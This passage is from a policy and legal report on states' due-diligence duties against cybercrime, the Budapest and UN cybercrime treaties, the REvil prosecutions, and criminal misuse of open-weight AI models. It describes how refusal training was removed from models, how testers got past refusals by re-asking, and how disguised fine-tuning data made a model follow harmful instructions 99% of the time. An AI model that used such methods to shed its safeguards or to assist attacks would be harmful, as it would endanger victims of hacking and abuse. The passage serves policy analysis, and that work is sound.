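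In 2021, experts from 25 governments explained what norm (c) means in practice. The victim state should notify the state the attack comes from. That state should acknowledge the message, which does not mean it accepts the accusation, and take reasonable steps within its capacity to investigate and end the attack. If it lacks the skill, it can ask other governments or companies for help. The experts did not expect states to monitor all activity on their networks.

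The norm's wording fits private attackers poorly. Strictly speaking, only states and international organizations commit internationally wrongful acts, so a gang that locks a pipeline company's computers commits a crime but does not break international law. The 2015 experts clearly meant to include private people, because elsewhere in the report they wrote about non-state actors committing "such acts". Lawyers usually solve the problem by asking whether the attack would have violated the victim state's rights if the host government had carried it out, but they disagree about what those rights are. Britain does not accept that breaking into computers in another state violates a separate rule of sovereignty, so fewer attacks would qualify under its view than under France's.

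A working group open to all UN members debated the norms from 2021 to 2025. Its final report, published in the United Nations' *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (2025), repeats norm (c) and keeps it voluntary. The report mentions due diligence as a matter of law only in a list of topics for discussion. Under norm (h), a state should respond to appropriate requests to mitigate attacks that come from its territory and target another state's critical infrastructure. The group suggested common templates for requests for assistance, so that the receiving state gets the information it needs.

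The group also noted that large language models had made malicious cyber activity easier for newcomers, but it proposed no norm specific to AI. The closest existing one is norm (i), under which states should seek to prevent the spread of malicious ICT tools. A government could cite it against the release of a model trained to write ransomware. It would have a weaker case against a general-purpose model, because the group described technologies as neutral and did not want measures against commercial hacking tools to deprive developing countries of access to ICT tools.

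*The Rules of the Road in Cyberspace, 10 Years Later*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, describes the final report as significantly watered down. The group did agree on a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism, which UNIDIR's *Unpacking Open Ended Working Group on ICT Security* (2026) calls perhaps the group's most significant innovation. The Global Mechanism works by consensus, so a single government can block a stronger rule. The UNIDIR paper also mentions a worldwide directory of government contacts. The directory may help more than the Global Mechanism in an emergency, since a victim state first has to know whom to call.

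### What the Tallinn Manual requires

*Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) gives the most detailed account of due diligence as binding law in cyberspace. A group of experts wrote it at the invitation of the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence, and the legal scholar Michael Schmitt edited it. It sets out the experts' own view of the law and does not bind any government.

Rule 6 requires a state to exercise due diligence so that nobody uses its territory, or computer systems under its government's control, for operations that affect other states' rights and have serious adverse consequences for them. Rule 7 requires it to take all feasible measures to end such operations. The consequences need not be physical. Shutting down a country's fuel supply would probably be serious enough, while defacing a ministry's website would not. CCDCOE describes the duty as an obligation of conduct and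 says the drafters agreed unanimously that it exists.

A state breaks the due diligence rule only if it knew or should have known of the cyber operation. It has actual knowledge if, for example, its intelligence service discovers the operation or another government sends it credible evidence. It has constructive knowledge if a reasonable government in its position would have noticed. Constructive knowledge is easier to prove when the attackers use the government's own computers or well-known malicious software that ordinary security products detect.

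Most of the experts held that the "should have known" standard does not require a state to search for unknown operations. A state must act against an operation that is under way or that someone is taking concrete steps to launch. They doubted that any government could detect every attack, and they worried about the effect of such monitoring on privacy. A duty to monitor would also make the knowledge requirement nearly pointless, because a state that missed an attack would be at fault even if it had no reason to suspect one. A minority would have required reasonable precautions.

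*The responsibility to inspect*, from the Indian think tank ORF, describes an awkward incentive that the majority's answer creates. The more closely a state monitors its networks, the more attacks it learns about and the more likely it is to be liable for failing to stop one. A state that does not monitor closely can plead ignorance. The constructive-knowledge rule is meant to prevent this, but another government will often struggle to prove what such a state should have known.

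Open-weight models make attacks even harder to detect in advance, because a person who prepares one on his own computer may produce no suspicious traffic until the attack begins.

### Which governments accept the duty

By April 2024, the CCDCOE had listed twelve states that regard due diligence in cyberspace as a binding obligation: Australia, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland. The African Union and the European Union also endorsed the duty in common positions that year.

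In the position that CCDCOE reproduces, France says that a state's failure to meet its due diligence duty can justify countermeasures or a referral to the Security Council. But France does not accept that the victim state may use force merely because the other state failed to stop private attackers, or was unable to.

Ireland accepts that constructive knowledge can be enough, according to its statement on the Cyber Policy Portal, a database of national cyber policies. Under another passage on the portal, states have no duty to monitor all activity, but they must take reasonable measures once they are aware of an identifiable risk that people in their jurisdiction intend to cause serious harm abroad. This duty would apply before an attack starts, for example when police know that a gang is preparing one.

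Britain and Canada are among the states that doubt international law imposes a general duty of due diligence in cyberspace. Britain argues that governments chose to call the UN norm non-binding, which suggests they did not think it described existing law. The United States told the UN in 2021 that it had not found enough state practice, followed out of a sense of legal obligation, to support a general duty. These governments may also have a practical motive, because criminals rent servers in countries with large hosting industries, and a binding duty would expose those countries to claims over attacks that merely pass through them.

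China and Russia are not on CCDCOE's list of twelve. China's 2017 strategy on international cooperation in cyberspace comes close to the norm in saying that no country should engage in, condone or support cyber activities that undermine another's national security. "Condone" seems to cover a government that tolerates private hackers, but the strategy does not specify what a government has to know or do. Russia has supported the UN norms in consensus reports but argues that voluntary norms are not enough and has proposed a binding treaty on information security. The United States would therefore have a firmer basis for a complaint to either government in the UN norm, which all three accept, than in a legal duty that it does not itself recognize.

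### Two treaties against cybercrime

States that join a criminal-law treaty accept specific duties, so the dispute over general due diligence matters less between them. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organization of European states, opened the first treaty on cybercrime, the Budapest Convention, for signature in November 2001. States outside Europe can also join. The convention has had 82 parties since Papua New Guinea joined in May 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026).

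Each party must criminalise breaking into computers, intercepting private data, damaging data, disrupting systems and certain other acts, such as computer fraud. It must give its police the power to preserve and collect electronic evidence. It must also help other parties with their investigations and keep a contact point open at all hours. If it refuses to extradite a suspect solely because the suspect is its citizen, it must refer the case to its own prosecutors when the other state asks.

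Many governments have found it easier to create cybercrime offences than to give police the powers to investigate them. Only 54% of states had specific powers over electronic evidence broadly in place by the end of 2025, according to CADE's *Council of Europe report shows near-global adoption of cybercrime laws*. A newer protocol on faster evidence-sharing had four parties in June 2026, one short of the five it needs to take effect.

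Neither China nor Russia has joined the Budapest Convention. Russia helped prepare it but was the only Council of Europe member not to sign, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism'*. Its officials had concluded that one article infringed Russian sovereignty. Alexander Seger, a former head of the convention committee's secretariat, thinks they misread the article. Russia proposed a UN treaty instead, and EU Cyber Direct, a European research project, notes that China consistently backed the idea.

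The General Assembly adopted the UN Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024, and governments began signing it in Hanoi in October 2025. A year later it had 96 signatories, as Kenneth Propp (2026) reports in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*. It will take effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification, but only Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam have ratified it.

| | Budapest Convention | UN Convention against Cybercrime |
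|---|---|---|
| Opened for signature | 2001 | 2025 |
| In force | Since 2004 | Not yet |
| Parties or ratifications | 82 | 3 of the 40 needed |
| United States | Party | Has not signed |
| China | Outside | Signed |
| Russia | Outside | Signed, plans to ratify with reservations |
| Sharing of electronic evidence | Any crime | The treaty's own offences and other serious crimes |

The duties in the UN treaty largely follow the Budapest model, and they could eventually oblige China and Russia to criminalize hacking and cooperate against it. But a state can join the treaty without accepting the clause that lets one party take another to the International Court of Justice. All three states that have ratified the treaty rejected that clause, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*. Ukraine relied on a clause of that kind when it sued Russia over terrorist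 financing. If Russia makes the same reservation, other parties will not be able to use the treaty to bring a similar case against it over ransomware.

### The human-rights dispute

According to Meduza, Russia originally asked for a treaty that also covered extremism, subversion and discrediting the authorities. The other negotiators kept these offences out, but critics think governments could still use the treaty against political opponents.

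Their main concern is the duty to share evidence. It extends to any serious crime, which Global Partners Digital's *UN Cyber Processes (AHC & UNCC)* defines as one with a maximum sentence of four years or more. Each government sets its own maximum sentences, so a state that punishes insults to its president with five years in prison could ask another state for a critic's messages, even if the critic never hacked anything.

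Supporters answer that a state may refuse a request if it has substantial grounds to believe the purpose is to punish someone for political opinions, religion or ethnic origin, or if the conduct is not a crime under its own law. The treaty also forbids governments to interpret it as permitting the suppression of human rights. Global Initiative, a research group on organized crime, sees the large number of signatures as a sign that these safeguards have satisfied the most suspicious Western governments.

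The safeguards should protect a critic whose data is in a country that wants to protect him. They do much less if both governments are repressive, because the treaty allows a state to refuse a request for data but does not require it to. The number of signatures is also weak evidence, since signing does not bind a government to the treaty's duties and few of these governments have ratified it. The Budapest Convention's evidence rules also cover any crime, including minor ones, so the critics' stronger argument is about which governments will use the UN treaty and who will monitor them.

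In January 2026, governments failed to agree on rules for the meetings at which parties will review the UN Cybercrime Convention (Samaya Anjum and Amy Abdalla, *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, 2026). They disagreed mainly about how far non-governmental groups could take part. One proposal would restrict references to the situation in particular countries, making it difficult to raise specific abuses. Another UN meeting, in January 2027, will consider whether to negotiate an additional protocol, and Propp fears that Russia will use it to revive its plans for controlling information.

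### Tool offences

Article 6 of the Budapest Convention and Article 11 of the UN Convention against Cybercrime require states to punish people who make or supply hacking tools, even if nobody has used the tools yet. The two provisions are nearly identical, and they are the closest precedent in treaty law for an offence of supplying an AI model built for crime.

A prosecutor must prove that the item is either a device or program designed or adapted primarily to commit one of the treaty's hacking offences, or a password or similar data that gives access to a computer. The prosecutor must also prove that the accused produced, sold, obtained, imported, distributed or possessed the item, or made it available to others. The accused must have acted intentionally and without right, and intended the item to be used for one of those offences.

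Suppose three people have the same program for locking a victim's files. A criminal who sells it to other criminals commits the offence. A security analyst who keeps a copy to write software that detects it does not, because she does not intend anyone to attack with it. A student who publishes it "for research" is harder to judge. The program is plainly an attack tool, but a prosecutor would have to prove that he wanted someone to commit a crime with it, not merely that he realized someone might.

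Neither article imposes liability where the purpose is not criminal, such as authorized testing or protection of a computer system. This protects a company that hires people to break into its own network. An independent researcher who probes a hospital's network without permission has less protection. She may intend to report the flaw, but entering the network can itself be the crime of illegal access, in which case she has used her tools to commit a crime.

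The word "primarily" would exclude most open-weight models. The drafters of the Budapest Convention considered covering only tools made exclusively for crime but feared that prosecutors could hardly ever prove that a tool had no other purpose. They also decided against covering every tool that criminals can use. Their explanatory report says the compromise will usually exclude dual-use devices. The publisher of a general-purpose model would therefore not commit the offence. A user who merely removed its refusal training probably wouldn't either, since the altered model would still have many other uses. Someone who retrained it mainly to produce ransomware and offered it to criminals might, if a court accepted that a model's weights are a computer program or device.

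The offence also covers only tools for hacking crimes, so neither article would apply to a model adapted specifically to design toxins. A state that wants to punish the supply of such a model has to rely on its weapons laws or create a new offence.

States can also opt out of much of the duty. Both treaties let a party make a reservation to the tool offence, as long as it still punishes the sale or distribution of passwords and similar data. Azerbaijan did so when it signed the UN treaty, and will generally impose criminal liability for the other acts only if they cause serious harm. This removes most of the benefit of an offence meant to let police intervene before an attack.

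### Colonial Pipeline and the American demands, 2021

On May 7, 2021, Colonial Pipeline shut down its 5,500-mile fuel pipeline after ransomware infected its business computers. The shutdown halted about half the fuel supply to the US East Coast, and the FBI blamed a gang called DarkSide, as Christian Vasquez (2021) reported in *Pipeline hackers wear a 'bull's-eye.' Will Biden act?*. The company paid a ransom of about $4.4 million and began restarting the pipeline on May 12.

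The next day President Joe Biden said the US government did not believe the Russian government was involved, but had strong reason to believe that the criminals were living in Russia. He was therefore not attributing the attack to Russia in the legal sense. According to the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on the Colonial Pipeline Incident* (2021), he wanted an international standard under which governments that know of criminal activity on their territory act against it. That standard is close to norm (c), which both countries had accepted six years earlier.

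At the end of May the REvil gang attacked JBS, the world's largest meat processor. Biden's press secretary then said Biden would tell President Vladimir Putin that "responsible states do not harbor ransomware criminals" (Fortune, 2021). The two presidents met in Geneva on June 16 and set up a group of experts from the White House and the Kremlin.

In July 2021, REvil used software from Kaseya, a Florida company, to infect businesses around the world. Biden telephoned Putin on July 9 and afterwards told reporters that he expected Russia to act against ransomware operations on its soil, even those the state did not sponsor, if the United States supplied enough information about who was responsible. When asked whether there would be consequences, he said yes, according to PBS's *Biden tells Putin Russia must crack down on cybercriminals*. American officials then gave Russia information about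 individuals through the experts' group.

These exchanges roughly followed the procedure the UN experts had described that year. The United States notified Russia, gave it details and asked it to investigate, so Russia could no longer claim ignorance.

### The REvil arrests, January 2022

On January 14, 2022, Russia's security service, the FSB, announced that it had searched 25 addresses and detained 14 people after an appeal from US authorities, as The Moscow Times reported in *Russia Says Dismantles REvil Hacker Group at U.S. Request* (2022). The FSB seized 426 million roubles, $600,000, €500,000 and 20 expensive cars. Two of the detainees were suspects in the Kaseya attack, according to RFE/RL.

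A senior US official welcomed the arrests that afternoon and said one of the detained men was responsible for the Colonial Pipeline attack. In the White House's *Background Press Call by a Senior Administration Official on Cybersecurity* (2022), the official credited the experts' group. After a reporter pointed out that the two countries have no extradition treaty, the official said the United States expected Russia to prosecute the men in its own courts.

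The announcement came while Russian troops were massing near Ukraine, on the same day as a cyberattack on Ukrainian websites. The US official said that Washington saw no connection between the arrests and the crisis, but declined to comment on the Kremlin's motives. Russia also gave up less by making the arrests than it might have, because REvil had already shut down in 2021.

### The prosecutions shrink

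Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, less than six weeks after the raids. Oleg Khramov, who led the Russian side of the experts' group, said in April that the White House had withdrawn from the talks and closed the channel, according to TASS's *US unilaterally shuts down communication channel with Russia on cybersecurity*. An American spokesperson said only that the group had not met since the war began. The two accounts are compatible, since the United States stopped the cooperation because of the invasion.

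By late May the case had narrowed to the theft of card details from two Mexicans living in the United States, according to Russian press reports summarized in CyberScoop's *REvil prosecutions reach a 'dead end,' Russian media reports* (2022). Russian officials blamed the Americans for not supplying evidence of the other crimes. One defence lawyer suggested releasing the hackers to work for the Russian security services against Ukrainian hackers.

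Russian courts convicted eight of the 14 detainees. In October 2024 a military court in St Petersburg sentenced four to up to six and a half years in prison. All four were convicted of illegal payment handling, and two also of using and distributing malware, as Pierluigi Paganini (2024) reported in *Four REvil Ransomware members sentenced for hacking and money laundering*. Four others received five-year sentences in June 2025 for trafficking stolen payment data and using malicious software. They were released because of the time they had already spent in detention, according to The Record's *Russia releases REvil members after convictions for payment card fraud* (2025). Their convictions did not cover REvil's ransomware attacks.

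American courts have punished ransomware crimes more severely when they could reach the suspect. A Ukrainian who worked with REvil and was arrested outside Russia received 13 years and seven months in prison for taking part in more than 2,500 attacks, according to the Justice Department's *Sodinokibi/REvil Affiliate Sentenced for Role in $700M Ransomware Scheme*. Aleksei Volkov, a Russian who helped other ransomware gangs, received 81 months after Italy arrested him in Rome and extradited him, according to the department's *Russian Citizen Sentenced to Prison for Hacking U.S. Companies*.

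### A state that can act and chooses when

The raids are strong evidence that Russia had the capacity to act. A service that can search 25 addresses and detain 14 suspects in one operation cannot plausibly claim to be unable to find ransomware gangs. Experts cited by RFE/RL say the Kremlin has usually ignored such gangs as long as they spare Russian targets. The gangs may also be useful to the government for attacks it wants to deny.

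Russia has a serious defence for the way the case ended. The victims, the damaged computers and many of the payment records were abroad. Oleg Shakirov, a cyber policy expert in Moscow, told CyberScoop that investigators would need information from the Americans or the victims when no Russian organization had been attacked. Due diligence is an obligation of conduct, so Russia could argue that it met the obligation by making arrests, holding trials and asking for the missing evidence. The United States made that argument easier when it closed the channel, however understandable its reason.

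But missing American evidence does not fully explain Russia's conduct. Russia had tolerated the gangs before the summit, when it could have asked Washington for help at any time. Investigators also had the suspects in custody and had searched their homes, and the malware convictions suggest that prosecutors could prove at least some computer crimes without American cooperation. Gavin Wilde, an analyst quoted in OCCRP's *Criminal Proxies Offer 'Perfect Cover' for Russian Cyber Offensive*, saw the decision not to pursue the attacks on US targets as a possible signal to other hackers that they were free to act. No public document confirms this interpretation of Russia's motive.

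The timing fits a government that uses enforcement as a bargaining tool. Russia acted after its president had agreed to talks with the United States, and the case shrank after the relationship collapsed. One episode cannot prove such a policy, since events would look similar if Russian police had sincerely tried and then run out of evidence. New cases could help distinguish the two explanations, because sincere but poorly informed police would keep arresting ransomware gangs when they received good information, while a bargaining government would stop once it expected nothing in return.

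The United States also judged Russia's response by the wrong measure at first. It asked for decisive action, which Russia could deliver with a single day of televised raids. Three and a half years later, no Russian court had convicted any of the 14 suspects for the attacks on Colonial Pipeline, JBS or Kaseya. A government that wants more than arrests has to ask what the charges are, whether they cover the attack it complained about, and what happened at trial. It also has to keep sending evidence when relations are bad, or the other government can blame any failure to convict on a lack of evidence.

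## Misuse of open-weight models and where states can intervene, 2023 to 2026

By autumn 2026, a criminal with little skill could download software that used an AI model to carry out much of a cyberattack. The REvil gang, by contrast, wrote its own ransomware and recruited partners to spread it. Nobody can recall published weights, so before governments promise each other to police the misuse of open models, they need to know how common it is and where officials can still detect it. Offenders already use open models to produce sexual abuse imagery on a large scale, and AI-assisted cybercrime is growing. The public evidence on biological and chemical weapons consists of experiments and forecasts.

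### Cybercrime

In July 2023, security researchers found a seller on a hacking forum offering WormGPT, a chatbot that wrote scam emails and malicious code without refusing. The seller said the chatbot ran on GPT-J, an open-weight model from 2021. The seller closed the service a month later, after journalists wrote about it.

In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team described an attack with malicious software that used an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba to generate commands to run on infected computers. The team linked the software to hackers from Russian military intelligence, so this was not private misuse. In August, the security company ESET reported finding ransomware that used one of OpenAI's open-weight models to write its code. The ransomware turned out to be an experiment by researchers at New York University and had not been used in an attack.

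Stronger evidence came in autumn 2026 from Artex, free software that uses a language model to test a network's defences by looking for weaknesses, breaking in and copying data. A Chinese security engineer published it in August on GitHub, a code-sharing website (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'*). Criminals and state-backed hackers adopted it. In November the FBI warned that some intruders had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. The alert, reprinted in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), describes attacks on South Korean financial institutions in which thieves took the personal information of about 67,000 people.

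Artex works with any large language model, so its use in an attack does not prove that the attacker ran an open-weight one. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gives better evidence that attackers use open-weight models. It has seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The NCSC thinks attackers' costs have fallen largely because they can combine tools like Artex with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorized access to closed models. It is unclear how many attackers use open models and how many use resellers.

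The NCSC also found that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that the tools did only what a typical attacker could already do, but faster, more thoroughly and at lower cost. The tools were also noisy, which makes them easy to detect for now.

The agency's forecasts go further. Martin (2026), in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that its chief executive warned in early November of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents, although experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the number of new software flaws. The increase that the agency reported three weeks later fits that warning. The AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure that NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) predicts within two years are still only a forecast. People can also blame AI too quickly. Several large American computer systems failed around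 the time of the FBI's alert, but Stanton (2026), in *What is ARTEX?*, found no evidence connecting the failures to Artex.

### How well open models hack in tests

Before OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to turn the model into the most dangerous version that a capable criminal could make. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars for computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They retrained the model to comply with harmful requests, which cut its refusals almost to zero without reducing its abilities. They then trained separate versions to be as good as possible at hacking and at biology.

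OpenAI trained a version of one of its gpt-oss models for hacking, using 264 exercises from security competitions. The retrained model improved only slightly on professional-level exercises and still scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model. On simulated networks, neither model completed an attack without hints. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that the retrained model had not reached "High", the company's threshold for significantly increasing the risk of severe harm, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI had an interest in that conclusion because it wanted to release the model, but its test was much tougher than the usual one, which counts how often an unaltered model refuses harmful requests.

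This reassurance did not last long, because later open models were much better at hacking. dig.watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the best American models in overall ability. In July, CAISI and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot had promised to publish by the end of that month. In ten attempts at the 32-step simulated attack that AISI had used on GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 completed the attack once and reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models (CAISI, 2026).

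Kimi K3 was much weaker than the best closed models at turning known software flaws into working attacks. It did not gain full control of the target in any of 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so in about 20. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting these tasks or the network attack.

Attackers may also choose open models because they cost less. AISI calculated that one long run of the simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused shorter hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again.

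AISI's latest results for closed models show what open ones may soon be able to do. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests on a simulated company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, whereas the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

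If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, one could match that result by the middle of 2027. This is an extrapolation, and AISI has cautioned that past lags do not show whether open models will repeat the latest jumps. But the record gives little reason to expect a long delay. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the 32-step attack. Kimi K3 completed it three months later, though much less reliably.

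The Zero Energy test was easier than a real attack in some ways. No security team defended the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. AISI had also switched off safeguards that OpenAI keeps on for the public, though users of an open model could switch off its safeguards too.

### Biological and chemical weapons

No one is publicly known to have used an open-weight model to make a biological or chemical weapon. The best-known chemical demonstration dates from 2022, when researchers at a small American drug company used their own software to search for toxic molecules. It generated about 40,000 in under six hours, including known nerve agents. The researchers made none of them. An attacker would still have to obtain the ingredients and do difficult, dangerous chemistry.

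OpenAI's worst-case test covered biology as well as hacking. Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss a web browser and trained it on specialist questions, including some about finding mistakes in laboratory instructions. The retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of four internal tests and did worse on the other three. It was generally slightly better than the open models then available, but the researchers had not retrained those models, so the comparison probably overstated gpt-oss's advantage. They also warned that a series of releases could each add only a little risk, yet the combined risk could become dangerous.

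A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. OpenAI cut some of the biology material in gpt-oss's training data by about half, but this had no clear effect on the model's biology scores. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered much more thoroughly for *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data with documents about biological threats removed. They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material.

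The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this retraining on 300 million tokens, or word fragments. They resisted it more than ten times as long as models protected by earlier methods applied after training, and they did no worse on unrelated subjects. But they could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt or gave them a search tool. Filtering is therefore a bigger obstacle to a novice than to a trained biologist who knows which papers to look for. It would also be harder to apply to hacking, which relies on much of the same knowledge as ordinary programming.

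*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether AI helps people with practical laboratory work. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either leading AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Participants worked alone on harmless tasks that resembled the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

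Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). But the AI group got further in 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and 69% of it succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have slightly hindered participants or substantially helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource.

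The participants used closed models without the separate safety classifiers that companies normally run, so their conditions were fairly close to those of someone using an open model of similar ability. The trial suggests that mid-2025 models did not let many novices do this work. It provides little evidence about the stronger open models of late 2026, or about trained scientists, who need help with different problems from those that stopped the undergraduates. Aum Shinrikyo, for example, had trained chemists when it made sarin.

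### Sexual abuse imagery

AI-generated sexual abuse imagery can itself be illegal, so investigators can confirm the crime without waiting for an attack. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such images and has them removed, reported that users of one dark-web forum had posted more than 20,000 AI-generated images in a month. Its analysts assessed about 11,000 of them and found that 2,978 broke British law. The charity said offenders could legally download the software they needed and then make as many images as they liked offline.

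The problem has since spread to video. The charity found 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. Better detection may explain some of this increase, but probably not all of it. This material also harms real children, because some offenders retrain models on pictures of children they know or of victims of earlier abuse.

In May 2024, the US Justice Department charged Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin man, with using Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model, to make thousands of such images. Prosecutors also accused him of sending some to a 15-year-old boy.

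The training data may have made the problem worse. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that a public collection of image links used to train early versions of Stable Diffusion linked to more than 1,000 confirmed images of child abuse. The collection's publisher withdrew it and in August 2024 issued a cleaned version, which could help only future models.

### Where a state can still intervene

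A person who wants to do harm with an open model has to obtain it, run it, perhaps retrain it, and then act outside the computer. At several of these steps, they may need a company that the state can regulate, or may leave evidence that police can find. These steps are intervention points, where a state can still detect or stop misuse after the weights have spread.

| Intervention point | What a state can see | What it misses when the model runs on private hardware | Privacy cost |
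|---|---|---|---|
| Model hosts | Uploads, accounts and download records | All use after the download, and copies from elsewhere | Records of lawful users' interests |
| Rented computing | Who pays, for which machines and for how long | Everything | Identity checks, or inspection of confidential work |
| Fine-tuning services | Training data and the altered model | Everything | Inspection of customers' data |
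| DNA and chemical suppliers | Orders, buyers and delivery addresses | Planning before an order, and purchases from careless suppliers | Disclosure of unpublished research |
| Payments | Senders, recipients and amounts | Crimes that involve no payment | Detailed records of people's lives |
| Ordinary police work | Complaints, attack traffic, tips and seized devices | Preparation that leaves no outside trace | Searches, undercover work and possibly message scanning |

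A person who owns suitable hardware can avoid rented computing and fine-tuning services. He needs a model host only once, to download the model, and not at all if a friend gives him the files. States can still intervene through suppliers, payments and police work wherever he runs the model, because he has to buy materials, collect money or attack someone.

Model hosts can remove a model clearly adapted for crime, but users may move it elsewhere. In May 2025 Civitai, a website for sharing image models, banned models that imitate real people after pressure from payment companies. By July, the news site 404 Media had found more than 5,000 such models that users had re-uploaded to Hugging Face. Similarly, the developer of Artex deleted the original in October 2026, but Greig reports that copies and a commercial version were still available a month later.

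Tracking who downloads a model is less useful than removing models built for crime, because download records don't distinguish a criminal from a student who downloads the same general-purpose model. A government that kept such records on everyone would learn about the interests of many innocent people and identify very few offenders. A host can see much more when it also runs the model for its users. The Russian malware found in Ukraine, for example, sent its requests to Hugging Face's own service, which could in principle have noticed and blocked them.

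Rented computing matters most for the largest models and for expensive retraining. The attacker in OpenAI's worst-case test would probably have to rent the large amount of computing needed. Removing refusals from a small model takes far less, and an attacker could do it at home. A cloud company knows who is paying and how long the machines run, but it cannot tell from usage figures alone whether a customer is designing a vaccine or a toxin. To find out, it would have to look at data that hospitals, banks and other customers pay it to protect. Checking customers' identities is much less intrusive, although criminals can use stolen accounts or choose a provider that does not check.

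Records from these companies can also help after an attack. The FBI published 102 internet addresses connected with Artex (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). If an address belongs to a hosting company, police can ask that company who rented the machine.

A fine-tuning service retrains a model on data a customer uploads. The service can inspect the data and test the altered model before handing it over, but a customer may hide their purpose. In 2024, Danny Halawi and colleagues disguised harmful training data so that each example looked innocent. They used the data to retrain a closed model through a commercial service, and the model then followed disguised harmful instructions 99% of the time. Closer inspection might catch more of these attempts, but the service would have to read private material such as medical records and unpublished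 product plans.

DNA suppliers can screen orders by comparing them with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms and checking who is buying, but this screening has had serious gaps. In a test arranged with the FBI, researchers at MIT ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 suppliers sent them. In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft scientists reported that AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that screening software often missed them. Updated versions of the software caught about 97% of the redesigned proteins most likely to work.

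Screening also has gaps when a laboratory makes DNA on its own machine. Many ingredients for chemical weapons have ordinary industrial uses, so suppliers have to judge whether an order makes sense for the buyer, for example when a new company with no laboratory wants an unusual quantity. For DNA at least, screening can be done with fairly little loss of privacy. Encrypted systems can flag a dangerous order without revealing the sequence, and with it a company's research, to the people who run the check.

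Payment records help most against people who commit crimes for money. A month after the Colonial Pipeline attack, the Justice Department traced part of the ransom through Bitcoin's public transaction record and seized about $2.3 million. In February 2025 Europol announced 25 arrests in an operation against a website that distributed AI-generated sexual abuse imagery, whose users had paid a small fee online for access. Payment records do not help against people who share such images for free, or against terrorists who do not want money. Broad monitoring of payments would also give officials detailed information about innocent people's health, beliefs and friendships.

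Companies can protect their own payments without monitoring customers. Constantin reports that the FBI wants organizations to require human approval for payments, so that an intruder's software cannot move money unnoticed.

Ordinary police work can succeed even if nobody saw the model being used. By early November 2026, researchers had found more than 1,600 Artex control panels that anyone could reach over the internet, although the FBI thought many more were hidden on private networks. The attacks also leave traces on victims' systems. If police have grounds to search a suspect's home, they may find the altered model, the suspect's instructions to it and the results on a computer there. A search is very intrusive, but a judge can limit it to one suspect.

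Anderegg allegedly made his images on his own laptop, where no AI company could see them. According to prosecutors, police learned of him because Instagram reported images he had sent through its messages, which it was able to examine. If only the sender and recipient can decrypt messages, the platform usually has to rely on complaints. A government could require phones to scan messages before encrypting them, but that would mean inspecting everyone's private messages to find a small number of offenders.

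## National laws against dangerous private uses of AI, 2023 to 2026

Governments deal with dangerous private uses of AI in three ways. Ordinary criminal laws, such as those against murder, hacking and making biological weapons, apply whatever tool the offender used. Tool offences, like those in the two cybercrime treaties, punish people for making, holding or supplying the means of a crime. Other laws require companies to take steps such as testing a model before release, screening DNA orders or deleting illegal files. A misuse pledge, in which one government promises others to criminalize and police certain private uses of AI, would add little where national law already applies early enough, so its value depends on the gaps in existing law.

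### American weapons and hacking crimes

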